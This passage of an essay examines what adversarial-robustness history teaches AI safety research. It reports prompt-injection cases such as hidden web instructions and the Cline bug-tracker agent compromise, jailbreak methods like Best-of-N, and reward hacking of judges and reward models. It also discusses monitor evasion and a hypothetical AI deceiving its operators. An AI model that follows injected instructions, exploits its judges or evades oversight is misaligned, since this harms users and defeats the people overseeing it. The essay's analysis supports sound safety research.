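David C concluded that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, so they should limit the damage it can do. For example, an agent reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the developer would give that stranger. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it. Gavish (2026), writing for Google's security team in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise said that prompt injection isn't the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

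Governments have started to treat AI agents as a security matter too. In May 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on adopting them carefully, issued jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain (CISA, 2026).

### How much harm has it done?

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses archived in October 2025. It confirmed about 12,000 instructions to AI systems, hidden or visible, on 9,676 pages, and found another 3,300 through two other search services. The paper calls such instructions widespread, though the 9,676 pages are about eight in every million searched. The true number is probably higher, because the search looked for known phrases and would have missed unusual wording.

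Site operators had planted about four-fifths of the instructions in the web archive, often to protect their content from AI systems or to detect automated visitors. Others wanted better publicity. Most of the people responsible weren't trying to steal anything. When Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on such pages, smaller models reading plain text followed the instructions most often, at a rate of up to 8%. The rate fell to around 1% or less when the models could see the page's layout.

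Google ran a similar search and published the results in April 2026. It found mainly pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, and attempts to keep AI systems away. A few pages tried to steal data or delete a visitor's files, but they were crude and unlikely to work. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Neither search provides much evidence about private email or social media, where an attacker can choose a victim.

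Other reports from 2026 describe more obvious motives. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In March, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported the first case it had seen of someone using hidden instructions to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer. *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (Walsh, 2026) describes white text on a white background in a US court filing. These are attempts, and the reports don't establish that anyone lost money. Successful attacks still come mostly from researchers. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four teams of them that broke AI agents within ten days in July.

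The clearest real incident involved Cline, an AI coding tool whose developers used an AI agent to sort messages on their public bug tracker. According to the AI Incident Database, an unknown person reportedly exploited this agent with hostile text, as part of a longer attack that obtained the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. On 17 February 2026, someone used such credentials to release an unauthorized version, which installed a second AI agent on users' computers without their consent. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026).

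The second agent wasn't malicious, and Cline found no evidence that anyone's data had leaked. One security researcher quoted by The Hacker News (2026) considered the overall impact low, and nobody knew who the attacker was or why they had done it. But the attacker could have used the same access to install malware on the same computers. The incident is in the database where Apruzzese's team had found no adversarial examples in 2022.

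### What did the early warnings get right?

Researchers in the late 2010s were right that people would try to control AI systems through their inputs, and that a capable model could still be vulnerable. Hidden instructions count as adversarial examples under Goodfellow's broad definition, but not under the definition in most papers, which covers only small changes to an input.

Researchers in the late 2010s were mostly wrong about who would carry out attacks and how. They prepared for experts with a copy of the model, but the attackers were spammers, pranksters and website owners who only needed to write a sentence. Researchers also concentrated on classifiers, which only produce a label, whereas the bug-tracker agent at Cline was dangerous because its mistake could lead to an action. The 2018 critique by Gilmer's team came close to this with a scenario in which a voice assistant unlocks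 a house or buys something after hearing a hostile recording. The team thought the scenario needed some doubtful assumptions, such as an assistant that doesn't ask for confirmation aloud.

Invisibility has mattered a little more than the critics expected. About 70% of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, so the page looks normal to a human visitor. But an attacker can write as much hidden text as they like, and a limit on pixel changes doesn't apply to it.

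Real attackers' preference for simple methods may not last either, because it depends on how much money and expertise the alternatives require. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as criminals use AI agents to automate their work and as the agents they target become more valuable. If an AI system can carry out a difficult attack cheaply, attackers no longer need the expertise to do it themselves and have less reason to prefer guessing.

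## What does this record say about judging current safety research?

OpenAI researchers wrote in 2017 that adversarial examples gave them "some traction on AI safety". In February 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explained how methods from robustness research might help with much more dangerous failures. If a powerful system can quickly do irreversible damage, one rare failure could be catastrophic even if the system performs well on average. He thought this problem was one of the most likely reasons that it might prove impossible to align systems built with existing kinds of machine learning.

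Christiano distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, a system behaves erratically when it meets something unfamiliar, or an attacker exploits the system. A network that mistakes a panda for a gibbon fails benignly. In a malign failure, the system keeps acting competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. Christiano cared mostly about malign failures, which he thought were less likely and might be possible to rule out completely.

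He put his hopes in adversarial training, verification and transparency (looking inside a network to see what it is computing). He took his examples of the first two from the robustness literature, including Goodfellow's 2014 paper and the certified defences of Raghunathan and colleagues. In his version of adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model do something catastrophic. An overseer, ideally smarter than the model, recognizes the catastrophe, and developers train the model not to repeat it.

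Christiano acknowledged that the search would always miss something. If finding the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds, a year of searching finds about 24 failures, and a second year finds only one more. He suggested helping the adversary, for example by letting it control some of the model's internal computation as well as its inputs. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* builds on his idea that a model should do well on average but needs only to behave "acceptably" on every input, which is a weaker requirement than always being right.

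### The injury classifier

Christiano also proposed an experiment to test adversarial training, and the nonprofit Redwood Research carried it out. In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), a podcast interview, the project's lead researcher said that Christiano divides alignment into two main problems: judging whether a system's actions are good and preventing rare catastrophes. Redwood worked on the second problem and chose a task where people could easily recognize a catastrophe.

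*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built to continue a story by one sentence without describing a new injury. One language model, trained on fan fiction, proposed sentences. A second, much smaller model served as a classifier. It estimated the chance that each sentence described a new injury, and the system discarded any sentence that scored too high. A "catastrophe" was an injury that the classifier let through.

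The team first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled story excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier scored as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score, based on the classifier's gradient, and suggested replacements that would lower the score. After each round, the team trained a new classifier with the new examples included.

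| Test | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find an adversarial example without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed among 2,447 in a random test | 2 | 2 |

Adversarial training about doubled the time an attack took, but the resulting half hour is still a small obstacle to anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe. The rate of ordinary failures didn't measurably change. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so a large improvement or decline could have gone undetected. Getting even this much information required contractors to label 100,033 excerpts, each at least twice.

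Most of the reliability came from a strict cut-off. The system discarded any sentence that the classifier rated as more than about 0.2% likely to involve injury. This also removed roughly a quarter of harmless excerpts, but readers noticed no loss of quality because the story model could propose another sentence. An image classifier can't use this approach because it has to classify the picture it is given.

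Redwood Research later judged its project more harshly than it had in the paper. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, which it published in September 2022, acknowledges that the project "fell well short" of its aim and that the first blog post about it had been too positive. A researcher using the tool had since needed only about 40 minutes to find a sentence that got past the classifier. In that sentence, a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly, but the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious.

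Redwood Research gave several reasons for the failure. Contractors had mostly submitted borderline injuries, so the classifier had never trained on the worst ones. The team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with its best tool, so contractors could reuse the same tricks. Much of the apparent gain may have come from the classifier learning to spot the style of these attacks. Networks trained on one-step image attacks had failed in much the same way.

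The team also thought it had chosen the wrong kind of catastrophe to study. A weak model can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the sentence. The team was worried about disasters such as an AI system hacking its own data centre to deceive its operators, which require skill and which a system can avoid by not attempting them. Because of this mismatch and its own mistakes, the team didn't count the project as a clean negative result. The project was fairly good evidence that adversarial training doesn't easily make a system reliable, but weak evidence about malign failures, the kind Christiano cared about most.

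### Carlini's warning

In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini (2024) presented his own field to alignment researchers as a cautionary tale. Researchers had written more than nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. The CIFAR-10 record had levelled off by the time he spoke, although when AutoAttack came out in 2020 it seemed to be rising in a straight line that would have put it near 90% by then.

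He argued that this problem should have been unusually easy to study, because the goal of giving an altered picture its original label is simple to state, and because gradient descent, the method that trains a network, also finds its mistakes. People can't run gradient descent on an ordinary compiled program, so they have to hunt for its bugs one by one. Even with this advantage, researchers published defences that didn't work.

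Carlini advised his audience not to choose a problem that is a "strict superset of the adversarial example problem". A chatbot that must never explain how to build a bomb has to withstand every adversarial prompt, so building one requires solving a version of the adversarial example problem. A plan that only needs a model to behave well with cooperative users doesn't have this difficulty.

The advice is sound, but it is less clear which safety problems it rules out. Carlini pointed out that if a determined attacker can't make a model misbehave, it won't misbehave by chance either. But a model that an attacker can fool may still be unlikely to fail by chance. For example, an attacker can easily flip the answer of a linear image classifier that random noise would practically never fool. So a successful attack on a safety method shows that the method can fail, but not that it will fail without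 an attacker. That depends on whether something else, such as the model's own training, pushes it towards the failure.

Gleave asked Carlini whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini thought it might, because a prompt is a list of perhaps a thousand words or word-parts from a fixed vocabulary, whereas an image can have a million continuous values. But he could test an image defence in two days, and he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model. Someone might therefore build a text defence that works without being able to show that it does.

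### Are language models a harder case?

Carlini and three coauthors developed this argument in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper argues that research on attacking and defending language models now deals with problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the old ones.

Attacks on chatbots are hard to define, partly because researchers may disagree about whether an answer is harmful, while they can easily agree that an image classifier has mislabeled a cat as a dog. There is also no natural limit on what the attacker can do, which may include role play, very long conversations or, with access to the weights, further training of the model. Some attacks technically succeed but are worthless, such as asking a chatbot to repeat a harmful paragraph, because the user learns nothing new from the output.

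The goal of unlearning, or making a model forget something, has also become vaguer. Unlearning originally meant removing the influence of a particular training example, and researchers had exact methods for doing so. With language models, developers may want to remove all dangerous knowledge about biological weapons but keep the rest of biology, and nobody can say exactly which knowledge counts as dangerous.

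Defences are harder to build for text than for images because good attacks on text are harder to find automatically. Text changes in discrete steps, so gradients guide the search much less than they do for pixels, and skilled people still found better attacks than programs did. Adversarial training needs a large supply of strong attacks, but developers mostly train on attacks they already know about.

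Evaluations are less reliable because researchers usually have another language model judge whether an answer is harmful. A defence that filters answers in roughly the same way can get a nearly perfect score and still let through harmful answers that the judge misses. A chatbot can also appear safe by refusing everything. And companies update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

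Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their position. One is that the work looks harder because the field has finally moved from toy problems to real ones. This is a fair point, and Gilmer's team had asked researchers to make this move in 2018. But the move left them without an easily measured target, and the greater importance of the new problems doesn't make them easier to measure.

Another objection is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks. An image classifier must label guacamole as "guacamole" but never give a cat that label, whereas a chatbot can refuse to explain bomb-making in every context. But an attacker can split a forbidden request into several innocent questions, and refusing all of those would make a chatbot much less useful. A third objection is that layers of safeguards around a model might be enough.

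The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. The authors reply that average resistance has improved, but most models still produce harmful answers under attack. Their phrase "not making any progress" is too strong for prompt injection, where attack success rates fell sharply by mid-2026. The argument was already circulating in 2025, before those results, and two of its four authors now work at Anthropic, which reported many of them. The results don't settle the matter, because they depend on which attacks the testers used, and the authors' main worry is that current tests miss the worst case.

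### Smaller problems, and the trouble with AI judges

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar diagnosis and concentrated on remedies. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* recommends that researchers work on parts of the problem that have a clear right answer. For example, they could test whether an attacker can make a model use a slur from a list, since a program can search the output for the word.

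A more ambitious proposal is to train a model to reveal a secret key only when it receives a particular hidden phrase. A program can check whether the model revealed the key. The hidden phrase is itself a successful attack, so any attack method that fails to extract the key is too weak. Zhang and colleagues checked their opponents' test similarly by planting an adversarial example near every image.

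Planted answers would replace a check that works for image attacks but not for language-model attacks. Researchers can test an image attack by removing the limit on how much it may change the image, because it should then always succeed. Language-model attacks often have no such limit and still fail without a lot of manual work. Schwinn and colleagues also expect language-model defences to get fewer independent tests than image defences did, because large models take so much computation to run and attack.

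The paper that proposes narrow tests also gives a good argument against them. People discovered that they could get most leading models of the time to comply with a harmful request by putting it in the past tense or asking politely. Automated attacks hadn't revealed this, and a test built around a hidden key wouldn't have either. Narrow tests can show whether attack methods are improving, but researchers still have to study whole products to find out how they fail.

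A later study by Schwinn and others, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), tested how reliably AI judges identify harmful answers. The study ran five kinds of attack on four openly available models and used one judge to pick out answers that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of those answers and found only 1,437 harmful. On a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, four other judges did only slightly better than guessing on average.

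Errors in judging whether answers are harmful can change which attack looks best. The Best-of-N attack sends a model the same question up to 10,000 times, with small random changes, and keeps the answer a judge rates most likely to be harmful. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in a thousand, 10,000 harmless answers produce about ten false successes. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but came last after correction for false successes.

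"Coin flip" describes only the difficult cases. One judge had already marked every labelled answer as harmful, rightly or wrongly, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognize. The study also couldn't measure how often that first judge missed real harm. The errors it did find make models look less safe than they are, whereas the bugs in image evaluations made defences look better than they were. Researchers who compare attacks or defences can't assume the errors will cancel out.

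### What if the model attacks its own judge?

Unreliable judges are an even bigger problem when developers use them to train models. Many plans for aligning a powerful AI system rely on a second machine learning system, a helper, to reward, supervise or inspect the main one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* sorts these plans by how easily the main system could exploit its helper and how strongly training would push it to do so.

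| Plan | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from a model of human preferences | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeatedly amplifying an imitator with copies of itself, then training on the result | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that inspect or test the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

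These ratings are FAR.AI's judgements from 2023, not measurements, but the reasoning behind them is clear. When a developer trains a system to get a high score from a helper, training rewards anything that raises the score, including exploiting the helper's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. The system can do this without wanting to deceive anyone or being very capable, since even simple search procedures find adversarial examples for networks far more complicated than themselves.

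Developers of language models have seen a mild form of this. Reward models can give high scores to gibberish, so developers usually penalize the main model for drifting too far from its original way of writing. People can also correct a helper that keeps learning during training, but only if they notice the exploit before the main model has learned to rely on it and aren't fooled by it themselves.

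Imitation is safer because the main system's task is to match examples, and exploiting a helper wouldn't help it do that, but it reaches only about human ability. Amplification is meant to exceed that level by letting an imitator consult copies of itself. A copy has little incentive to ask questions that would confuse the others, but if it does so by accident, one bad answer can spread through the rest.

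FAR.AI thought researchers could either make the helpers robust or design alignment methods that still work when a helper fails. It preferred to look for fault-tolerant methods because thousands of researchers had already tried to make models robust and had made only modest progress. This fits Carlini's advice to choose a problem that doesn't include adversarial examples.

### Questions to ask of a research agenda

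The history of robustness research suggests five questions for anyone deciding whether to fund, join or believe a programme of safety research.

1. Is success defined clearly enough for an experiment to fail? Robust accuracy at 8/255 is; "doesn't produce harmful answers" isn't, until somebody says who decides.
2. Can outsiders test the claim? Most of what people know about broken defences comes from researchers who had the code and weights and no stake in the result.
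3. Does the toy problem sit inside the real one? If it does, failure on the toy problem is bad news for the real one. Success still proves little, because the real problem may contain a great deal more.
4. Would anyone notice a failure? A weak attack makes a defence look strong, so researchers need tests where they know the right answer in advance.
5. Do the strongest available tests show progress? Scores on older tests can rise while a new attack works as well as ever.

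In 2017, work on image classifiers would have done very well on the first two questions, but researchers still took years to expose the bad defences, and progress after that was slow. Good answers therefore make it more likely that people will find out if a research programme isn't succeeding, but they don't predict that it will succeed.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors. In debate, the best-known method, AI systems argue for competing answers in front of a weaker judge. Researchers hope that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in a false answer can recognize it when the opposing system points it out.

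The field has a workable definition of success, called sandwiching. A weaker group of people, helped by a model, tries to match a stronger group's performance on a task. Because the stronger group's answers are available, researchers can tell when the method fails. Experiments with a weak AI judge and questions with known answers work similarly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) compares the labels a weaker judge gives after a debate with those it gives after hearing from a single adviser or seeing only the answer.

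In these experiments, as in the real problem, the judge is weaker than the system it supervises. But they provide less evidence about supervising a system more capable than every human expert, where nobody knows the correct answers. Researchers have therefore started to measure how well oversight works as the gap in skill grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill, but success in all four games fell as the supervised system became stronger.

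This result is unwelcome but useful, because oversight researchers already have an estimate of how quickly their methods get worse and can check whether a new method slows the decline. Robustness researchers spent years reporting performance against particular attacks before they had comparable long-run figures. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) also cites work on when weak judges can supervise stronger models and when this fails.

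The evidence on reward hacking is mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate kept the judge robust throughout training, and contrasts this with other research in which accuracy rose but reward hacking got worse. The paper tests the judge while another model is learning to win its approval, which is a much harder test than a fixed set of questions. But one training run exposes the judge only to the attacks that emerge during that run. A stronger test would freeze the judge and train a new debater solely to fool it, as Wang's team did with KataGo.

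Some researchers want guarantees instead. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes a way to supervise deployed AI agents with formal guarantees based on conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that use past cases to set a threshold with a known error rate. Such guarantees normally assume that new cases resemble the old ones, and an attacker would try to make that assumption false. As with certified image classifiers, a correct guarantee may not cover the case that matters.

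Scalable oversight is well defined and its decline is well measured, but its weakness is that it depends on a helper that training pushes the main system to exploit. It comes close to the kind of problem Carlini warned against. Developers have good reason to use debate as one source of evidence, but not yet to rely on the judge alone.

### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how a network computes its answers, have a looser definition of success. Elimadi's experiments on GPT-2 Small showed that the size of a circuit can depend heavily on how much of the behaviour it has to reproduce. Someone who reports a small, understandable circuit may have just required it to reproduce less of the behaviour. The part left out could be the part that matters for safety, since a rare catastrophe would contribute very little to the average.

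Outsiders can repeat much of this work on open models, and researchers have some good ways to notice mistakes. In small artificial networks, they choose the features themselves, so they know what a correct explanation looks like. Researchers can't do this check on real networks, so Gorton and Lewis could measure superposition in them only indirectly.

Stevinson and colleagues tested how well their result from a toy model carried over to photographs, and reported where the theory worked and where it failed. A neat result in a small network needs a comparison like this before it can count as evidence about a large one.

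The record is more worrying when interpretability is used as a defence, because a tool that correctly explains ordinary behaviour can still fail against someone trying to evade it. Some developers look for directions in a model's internal activity that signal bad behaviour, then use them to block it. Rando and colleagues compare this with the broken detectors of adversarial images from 2017, and note that researchers have already found ways around some of the new methods.

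A model has less opportunity to mislead a tool that reads its weights than a judge that reads its answers, because it doesn't set its own weights directly. That advantage shrinks if developers act on the tool's reports. A company that has spent a fortune on a model won't want to discard it after one bad inspection. It will adjust the training and inspect the model again, perhaps many times, until the tool finds nothing. By then the model may be safe, or it may have problems the tool can't detect. Keeping one inspection method out of training entirely would help distinguish the two cases.

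### How much can one field teach?

Robustness research may be a poor guide to other fields. In the forecasting contest that began in 2021, it was the only one of four areas to progress more slowly than forecasters expected. Someone who had picked mathematics as the comparison would have concluded that research moves faster than expected. Cryptographers also spent decades designing ciphers that were broken before they produced lasting ones. A safety researcher can reasonably argue that nine thousand papers on image classifiers are weak evidence about a different problem with different methods.

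The reply is strongest for research that doesn't involve an attacker or anything that behaves like one. It is weaker for scalable oversight and for filters against misuse, where a model or a person searches for mistakes. Even in those areas, the lesson most likely to carry over is that researchers find it hard to test their own defences, because that difficulty depends more on the people doing the testing than on the use of images.

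Safety may also not require perfect behaviour in the worst case. To separate cats from dogs in every possible picture, an image classifier has to get a very complicated boundary right. A model that must never sabotage its operators may have a much simpler rule to follow, with many ways to satisfy it. This was Christiano's reason for hope, and Redwood's experience didn't disprove it, because spotting injuries in fiction was closer to telling cats from dogs. The hope is still speculative. Someone would have to show that "never sabotage" stays simple when a model works through thousands of steps that people can't easily check.

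Safeguards around a model can make up for some of its weaknesses. Suppose three filters each stop 90% of attacks. If their mistakes are unrelated, only

$$0.1^3 = 0.1\%$$

of attacks get past all three. If the same trick fools every filter, 10% still do. The 2026 study of AI judges suggests that their mistakes are far from unrelated. One judge was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time on answers that all the other judges had got wrong. Companies would do better to combine safeguards that work differently, such as a filter, a limit on what an agent may do and a check by a person.

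Language models give defenders some options that image classifiers didn't. An image classifier outputs only a label, which gives a second system nothing to inspect. A chatbot's answer has content, and Schwinn and colleagues point to strong results from classifiers that check both requests and answers. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems protect users, but warn that secrecy and complexity make them hard to test. These views are compatible, and a company can use a safeguard it doesn't fully understand as long as it doesn't present the safeguard as proof of safety.

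Finally, the people who broke those defences also worked out how to test a defence properly, wrote the methods down and made them standard enough that an outsider could check a claim in days. Redwood corrected its own overstatement within about four months of its first post, much faster than most image researchers corrected theirs. Schwinn and colleagues promised to revisit their arguments a year or more after publishing them, and invited critics to join in.

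This kind of checking worked because researchers could download a model and attack the same version its developers had tested. Companies rarely allow that with their leading language models. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that companies give researchers access to fixed versions for a guaranteed period. Otherwise, when an old attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the developer has repaired the weakness or only blocked that attack.
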